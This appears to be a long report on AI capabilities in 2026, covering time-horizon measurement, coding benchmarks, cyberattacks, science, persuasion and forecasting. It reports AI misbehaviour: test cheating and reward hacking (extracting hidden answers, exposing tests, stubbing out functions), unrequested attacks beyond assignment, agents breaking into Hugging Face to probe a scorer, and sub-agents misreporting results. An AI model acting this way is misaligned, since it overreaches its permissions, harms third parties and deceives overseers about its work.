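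The same multiple on this scale can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. On this reading, the steep rise from GPT-4 to the models of early 2025 somewhat overstates their progress, and the later gains are harder to achieve.

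### Where the measurement breaks down

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. By 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left its estimate with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR also had only 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just five of them and estimated the rest. It now warns that any model result above 16 hours is unreliable.

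Because there are so few long tasks, the result can depend on how a handful of runs are scored. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it added code to its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives a horizon of more than 270 hours, because the model then rarely fails on long tasks. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but leaves no data for several of the most important long tasks. METR does not endorse any of the three figures. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

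Some critics think the measure was misleading well before it reached this limit. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that people use it to forecast very capable AI, although it rests on contrived tasks and a small, biased sample of human testers. A computer scores every task, none involves working with anyone else, and few penalize mistakes. METR concedes much of this. It compares its human testers to new hires who have never seen the project, and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when tests score it.

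METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tries to answer both complaints. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review account of the changes. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models' judgement lagged behind, and when they designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

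Data from inside OpenAI also suggest that AI models are better at tidy tasks than at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at the tasks OpenAI's staff give its models and found that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, so this may not hold across the industry.

### When the tests are wrong

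SWE-bench Verified was for some time the coding benchmark that AI developers competed on. It has 500 problems taken from open-source projects. For each problem, the model gets a report of a bug or missing feature and has to change the code, and the benchmark runs tests on the result. OpenAI published this version in 2024 after having software developers screen the problems for faults.

In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or one in six of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore mean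 only that a model remembered the accepted answer or happened to guess what the tests required. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

Code can be checked only as far as somebody has written good tests for it. SWE-bench's tests failed some correct programs, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed some of METR's tests without doing the work. Careful people prepared both sets of tests, and most software has worse tests or none.

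### Half a million lines in eleven days

With good tests, AI can complete large programming projects much faster than people. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the language Zig into Rust, which catches many memory errors before a program runs. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Claude translated 535,496 lines in eleven days under one engineer's supervision. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

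Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code, and Claude turned the discussion into written rules. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw the change without the writer's reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. The first full draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors. When told to make the code compile, some copies replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones, so Sumner tightened the rules for reviewers. He mostly corrected the process in this way and left the code to Claude.

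The project was unusually well suited to AI. The new program had to do whatever the old one did, so nobody had to decide how it should behave. Bun already had a test suite that makes more than a million checks and works whatever language Bun is written in. Even so, 19 known faults got through, most of them in places where the same line of code means different things in Zig and Rust. The team has since fixed them, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the old one.

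Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a model that Anthropic had not yet released. Willison (2026), an outsider, confirmed part of his account by finding the Rust version running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and therefore on a very large number of computers. As of 19 July, Bun had not yet released the Rust version as an ordinary numbered version.

### From more code to more software

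Most programming has no finished program to copy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double their output within a year, and measured that output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

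AI did not cause all of that, since other things changed at the company too. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they took up AI with the change over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave much smaller average effects, roughly 14% and 18%, with only weak statistical support. The gain was concentrated in newer code. In projects begun before 2022 it was about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

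Human reviewers could not keep up. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. It is reassuring that the company did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but that measure excludes faults nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

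Open-source AI projects show a milder version of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active accounts probably explain most of it.

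Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied what happens to the extra code by comparing more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of AI tool, up to agents that work unattended, recorded 180% more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases (finished versions for people to use).

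To explain this, Demirer and colleagues treat software as a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. They estimate that the two are very poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. For example, suppose output is (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), where *X* is the supply of code and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. This formula has the same elasticity and gives the two equal weight. Multiplying the code by 2.8, which is the 180% increase, raises output by 24%, while an infinite supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Any substantial further gain therefore has to come from the human stage.

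Even the extra releases may not have attracted users. The number of new apps rose overall across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them; the data are not enough to tell which.

Writing code has therefore become fast, while the work around it is still slow. Somebody has to decide what is worth building, specify exactly what it should do, and judge whether the result is acceptable. These tasks need experience, which may be why *Who is using AI to code* (2026), published in *Science*, found that AI raised the output of senior developers but did not significantly benefit those early in their careers. Better models could take over more of these tasks. Sumner already used AI reviewers and read only part of the code himself. But his reviewers could compare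 the new program with an old one that worked, whereas a reviewer of something new has to know what its users want.

### Breaking into computers

Computer security is closely related to programming but gives clearer feedback. An attempt to break into a system gains access or fails, and the attacker usually finds out at once. Success doesn't depend on a colleague's opinion or on anyone wanting the result, which removes much of what slows ordinary software development.

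The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One of its ranges requires 32 consecutive steps, and errors compound over a chain that long. A model that got each step right 90% of the time and could never retry would finish all 32 in about 3% of attempts. At 98% a step, it would finish in about half. To complete such a range, a model has to notice its mistakes and recover from them.

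Recent models can carry out complicated attacks in simulation, sometimes without being asked. In September 2026 AISI reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the model's assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. A 29% success rate would be poor for a programmer, but it is alarming for unrequested attacks because, if runs are independent, the chance of at least one such attack in five runs is about 82%.

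This has already happened outside a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This is a more dangerous form of the cheating METR had seen in its coding tests a month earlier. Agents that are good at finding weaknesses can also find weaknesses in the systems meant to contain or grade them.

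On 1 September OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its own scale. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full abilities. Restricting access gives defenders some time, but only if the safeguards hold and no competitor releases an equally capable model without them.

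Defenders can use the same skill. After the Bun port, Sumner's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. It also set up a program that constantly feeds strange inputs to Bun's parsers and passes any failure to Claude, which writes a fix. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes, each of which a person reviews. Attackers can skip that review, and they need only one computer that still has the fault, while defenders have to get the repaired version to everyone who uses the software. An early lead in security skill may therefore help attackers first, even if it makes software safer in the end.

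### How far above people

Claude is superhuman in speed and cost at porting a large, thoroughly tested program. No team of specialists could have finished the port within eleven days, as Claude did, and the work probably cost well below a year's pay for three engineers. However, the best engineers might have made fewer mistakes than Claude's 19 if they had a year.

Time horizons cannot show that models are superhuman at programming in general. METR's human testers are good professionals with about five years' experience on average, working on unfamiliar projects, so a long horizon shows that a model can do what such people do. The best models outperform the typical professional on self-contained tasks with clear tests, mainly because they are much faster. Their ability to build new software from a vague request is harder to judge. They write the code well, but the studies of real companies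 suggest that they still depend on people for much of the other work.

In security, the best models can plan and complete attacks that would take a person expertise, and they can run hundreds of attempts at once. None of the results above includes a comparison with the best human intruders on the same targets, so they don't show that AI is superhuman at hacking. AI hardly needs to be superhuman to be dangerous, since 700 copies of a system no better than a competent professional were enough to break into Hugging Face.

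## Scientific research and AI research

Feedback is slower in science than in hacking. A biologist may wait weeks to learn whether an experiment worked, and years to learn whether the result was important. "Scientific reasoning" covers several skills, which AI systems have acquired at different speeds. The systems are excellent at answering hard questions and increasingly able to design and run a study, but there is much less evidence that they can judge whether a result matters.

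Once AI systems can do most AI research, they can speed up work on their successors, which may then quickly become superhuman at the remaining skills. The timing of this automation therefore determines how much time is left to use the first superhuman skills for safety research.

### Answering hard questions

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions at the frontier of many academic fields, most of which need a short exact answer. In February 2026 Google reported that its Gemini 3.1 Pro model scored about 94% on GPQA Diamond and about 44% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Several stronger models have come out since, so the Humanity's Last Exam figure is probably out of date. GPQA Diamond can barely distinguish the best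 models from each other now.

Both tests consist of questions with known answers. A high score shows that a model can recall a lot of information and reason from it, which is useful to a scientist, but much of a scientist's work is on questions nobody has answered yet.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners do better in a laboratory when they can consult models that may know more biology than most biologists. The randomised trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them worked with only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

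The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Each task had a goal but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so.

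The ratio of those two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. With nine successes in total, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate benefit, but it is better evidence against a very large one.

The detailed results suggest a small benefit. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

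The participants' chat logs partly explain why the models did not help more. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the cloning task they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because beginners need to see how to hold a pipette. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

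The trial measured what beginners can do with a model's advice, not whether a model can plan experiments for experts to carry out. It also used models from mid-2025, which are well behind today's.

### Designing proteins

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a more recent test that did not involve a beginner. The company asked two Claude models to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Claude chose where on each target the binder should attach, ran specialised design programs already used in the field, and selected its best candidates. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

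Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and 354 of its 1,320 designs worked, or about 27%. In typical design campaigns, 10–15% work. For one target, the protein RBX1, Adaptyv had earlier run an open competition in which 3.7% of the entries bound. Of Claude's designs for RBX1, 40% bound, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning entry.

This is the closest thing in experimental science to a superhuman result, but it was not a controlled study. Nobody gave human designers the same targets, deadline and resources, which included up to 12,500 Nvidia H100 GPU-hours for a single 48-hour session. Most of the targets were also standard test cases that many groups had already studied. Success also varied by target and model. None of the 90 designs against maltose-binding protein clearly worked. On TNFα, a target that several expert groups have struggled with, the weaker of the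 two models succeeded and the stronger one failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

In a second test, Claude Opus 5 processed a contract laboratory's raw measurements of a chemical sample in 23 minutes and got almost the same purity as the laboratory, 96.4% against 96.33%. The laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement, but most of that time was spent waiting, and a company could remove much of the wait by other means. According to the laboratory's records, hands-on processing took only about two minutes for each spectrum of this kind.

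### A discovery somebody had already made

In binder design, a person chooses the target. In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that Claude had done something closer to discovery. According to *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude made the finding "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The discovery of CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, also began when somebody noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA.

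The scientists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and supplied five known ones. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 enzymes, which Claude then narrowed to the 20 most compelling. One agent found that the gene for an odd-looking enzyme sat beside a long run of repeated DNA.

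*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage et al.), Anthropic's own paper on the work, explains why this is more than a fast database search. An ordinary search program sorts genes by features listed in advance, so it misses any oddity not on the list. Human experts catch such oddities by looking at the sequences, but they can't look at billions of them. The session transcripts show Claude reading the raw DNA and remarking on the repeats. If that is what happened, Claude did a small piece of what scientists mean by taste, which is noticing that something is strange enough to follow up.

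Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. They had not published their work, but they had used Claude regularly for the last three of those years, and Mestre had shared with it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Irish Times, reports that he had also told Claude about a 2022 experiment whose data helped him identify the repeats. Anthropic's agents retrieved the same data. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field already knew about these systems.

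Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not see those conversations. Mestre accepts that it could be a coincidence, since everyone in the field analyses similar data. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* concludes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. The transcripts can't settle whether it did, because they record what Claude did during the search, not what it had learned beforehand. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of its training data.

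If Anthropic is right, Claude independently found in a day something that a specialist had recognised only after years of looking at these enzymes. That would be impressive even though Claude came second, but it wouldn't show that Claude can tell an important finding from a curious one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the enzyme system might be a new gene-editing mechanism, but nobody has shown what it does. The description on Anthropic's announcement page still gave its function as unknown when the company updated the announcement on 28 October. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary.

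### Can AI do AI research?

AI agents can run AI research experiments themselves, because the experiments happen on computers rather than in a wet lab. AI systems have already beaten expert results on narrow research tasks with a fixed metric, such as making a small language model train faster. Their performance is harder to assess on open-ended questions, where part of the job is deciding what to measure.

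Some developers have sent AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. In 2025, one of three papers written by the automated system AI Scientist-v2 scored well enough to be accepted at a workshop. This is weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and because peer review is noisy. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

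In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, gave the central question of each to an AI agent, and asked the original researchers to grade its work. The agent couldn't find the answers on the web, and the graders had spent months on the same question. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for.

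The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running on general-purpose software that let it delegate work to copies of itself. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, a separate budget for experiments, and access to AI reviewing tools.

The AI surveyed the literature, repaired its computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The original researchers found the AI's first ideas sensible and close to their own.

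They rejected both papers anyway, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. Both projects went wrong when the agent's first ideas ran into difficulty. In the persona study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study, it discarded six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and then used the remaining days to argue that no good detector of this kind existed. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded that paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to this conclusion "a huge leap".

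The agent's own reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It never started again with a new approach, though it finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. The agent was more honest than many of the study's authors had expected. Copies of the model misreported results five times, but the agent in charge caught all five.

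Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team had already argued that runaway self-improvement is not imminent, which could have influenced how they read the logs. They released most of the material so that others can judge. The team's forecasts were mixed. Before the experiment, twelve of the collaborators gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, but nearly all of them wrongly expected the agent to get stuck on the engineering.

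A weak model or poor software could explain the failure, so the team repeated the data-shift study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes, though it found realistic data. It also spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. Neither run used the strongest model available, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited what it could do in advanced AI research and the team could not test it fairly.

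The largest uncertainty is how much this kind of research matters to AI progress. Developers may get most of their gains from well-specified engineering that agents already do well, such as improving a known metric or making training cheaper. In that case, AI could greatly speed up AI development before it can write a good paper.

### What the companies report about themselves

Only the AI companies can see how their own research is changing, so the most direct measures are also the least independent. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that completes well-defined research tasks of a few days' human work while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in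 more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help is still useful, but someone has to monitor it and know when to intervene.

OpenAI has made other claims that are hard to assess from outside. In July it said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page safety report on the model doesn't mention this.

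In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, supervised by people, led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the ratings may count work as led by AI when a person would say they had led it themselves. The change over six months is probably more informative than either figure, if the rating method stayed the same.

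An older measure gives a much higher number. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The two figures are compatible because Claude can write all the code for a project that a person leads by deciding what to try and interpreting the result.

Even so, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Claude can lead 26% of the work without doubling the pace. If that work used to take 26% of the total time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require Claude to take over half of the work. In reality, Claude also speeds up work that people lead, but its own work still takes time, and experiments have to wait for computers. A doubling may not be far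 off, since Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that dramatic acceleration may be imminent.

The companies report that agents do a fast-growing share of the work, while the one independent test found that agents could do the engineering but could not answer the research questions. The two results are consistent if people at the companies still direct the work. This would be much easier to check if the companies let outsiders rate a random sample of their projects.

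### Why science trails mathematics

The simplest reason is that experiments are slow. A proof checker that takes a minute can check more than half a million attempts a year, while a laboratory experiment that takes three weeks allows about 17 rounds. A laboratory can test many designs at once, as the protein companies did, but the designer still has to wait for the results before improving the designs. This wait limits training as well as research, because reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts.

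Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, predicts that physical research will advance proportionally less by 2030 than anything digital, and names mathematics and software as fields with few experimental bottlenecks. Approval can be even slower than physical research. Drugs that pass clinical trials by 2030 were already in development when Epoch wrote the report.

Data are a second obstacle. Biological data may be spread over databases built for people to browse, whereas a math problem often fits on a page. In a post for Anthropic, Laura Luebbert describes asking several AI agents to collect virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% when her team gave them a dedicated retrieval tool. Better software can evidently fix some retrieval problems without a better model.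 Other data don't exist until somebody pays for an experiment, and the experiment may not give a clear answer. Anthropic had to leave a sixteenth protein target out of its results because the protein clumped together and stuck to everything.

AI research mostly doesn't need a wet laboratory, though large training runs are slow and expensive too. Researchers still need taste to decide which question is worth a month of work, whether a failed test means that the idea is wrong or the test was poor, and when to give up. Those decisions are hard to grade automatically, so developers have had little to train on.

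This could change quickly. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, much as it has started to automate mathematics, according to the introduction to his lectures by Christiano and Wiblin. The rejected papers suggest one possible route. The AI reviewers recognised faults that the agent couldn't fix, and if models can judge research better than they can do it, developers could use those judgements as a training signal. But a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive, so somebody has to test the AI reviewers on good papers as well as bad ones.

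## Persuasion, forecasting and office work

AI models already out-argue debate champions in text chats, forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, and often match a professional on a single piece of office work. No program can check whether an argument is convincing or a business report is good, and nobody can score a forecast until the event has happened. These results suggest that AI can improve quickly even at tasks that are hard to check.

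Weaker feedback may therefore be enough for a skill to advance early. For example, people can say whether they changed their minds, and a client can pick the better of two reports. How useful this feedback is for training depends on how soon it arrives and how closely it matches what people really want.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted about it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

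| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The best individual, a coached debater, shifted opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, four points less than AI did.

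AI won by saying more. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. With those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

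In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. When the researchers surveyed people from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

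AI is therefore superhuman at changing a stranger's opinion in a short text chat, at least compared with these debaters and canvassers. Experienced negotiators, experienced politicians or a friend the listener already trusts might do better. The experiments did not test speech, which debaters and canvassers mostly train for. The software also blocked pasting, so the human persuaders could not use prepared answers the way a real campaigner would.

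The score is available as soon as the chat ends. The study paid participants about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation costs less than £3 in pay and a developer could afford to collect a great many. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, does not allow most of the transcripts to be shared, partly because transcripts labelled with results could help train persuasion models. Such training would reward a model for changing minds whether or not its claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

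### How to score a forecast

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens, unlike answers to most philosophical questions. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

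Over many events with a true probability of 80%, this forecaster averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Always saying 60% would average 0.20, as would always saying 100%. Forecasters do best by giving their honest probability, which makes the score a good training signal in principle. But a single result is weak evidence of skill, because even a perfect forecaster gets a poor score of 0.64 on one in five of these events.

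### AI against the best forecasters

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a forecasting platform, and the Cup's questions cover events over about four months, such as the price of oil. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth, while people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang of Texas spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning bot, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

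The Cup is only a loose test against the best people, because they may not enter. Many entrants also answer only some of the questions, while a bot can easily answer them all. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd in a field of 1,130 people. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

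Metaculus runs a stricter contest in which ten of its professional forecasters, the Pros, answer the same questions as the bots. It combines the Pros' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what happened. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

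| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The Pros have won every time, but their lead has almost vanished. For the 99 shared questions in the spring contest, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the bots' score, so the true difference is probably small whichever team is better. The best individual forecasters are still human. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

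The benchmark ForecastBench uses a form of the Brier score to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all dated from 2024, so improving AI systems were being compared with a two-year-old human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also lists the old baseline as a caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

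Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and most competitors see the crowd's estimate before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price. None did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without the price, the benchmark's own test models did barely better than always answering 50%. The superforecasters also saw the price, so comparing the models with them is fair in that respect, but both groups get much of their accuracy from the crowd.

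AI has roughly matched the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but has not clearly surpassed them. It is much faster and cheaper. A forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that AI still has worse judgement than people but can often use research in place of judgement. For example, the company's agent read election results in Amharic for one question.

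### Forecasts that take longer to score

Waiting for events would make training slow, so developers run their bots on past questions using only the news available at the time. They can repeat this as often as they like, which wouldn't work with people, who remember what happened. The method works only if the model did not learn the outcome during training. It also can't show how well today's bots forecast decades ahead, because they haven't existed for long enough.

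Policy decisions often need conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if a government passes a law. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on these questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts at the institute still think AI is worse at them than the top superforecasters. The institute is now studying cause and effect in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

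Forecasts of AI progress are also weak, and these are the forecasts safety researchers need most. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. By November, Claude and a mathematician had produced the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but Astral Codex Ten says forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

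### A single piece of office work

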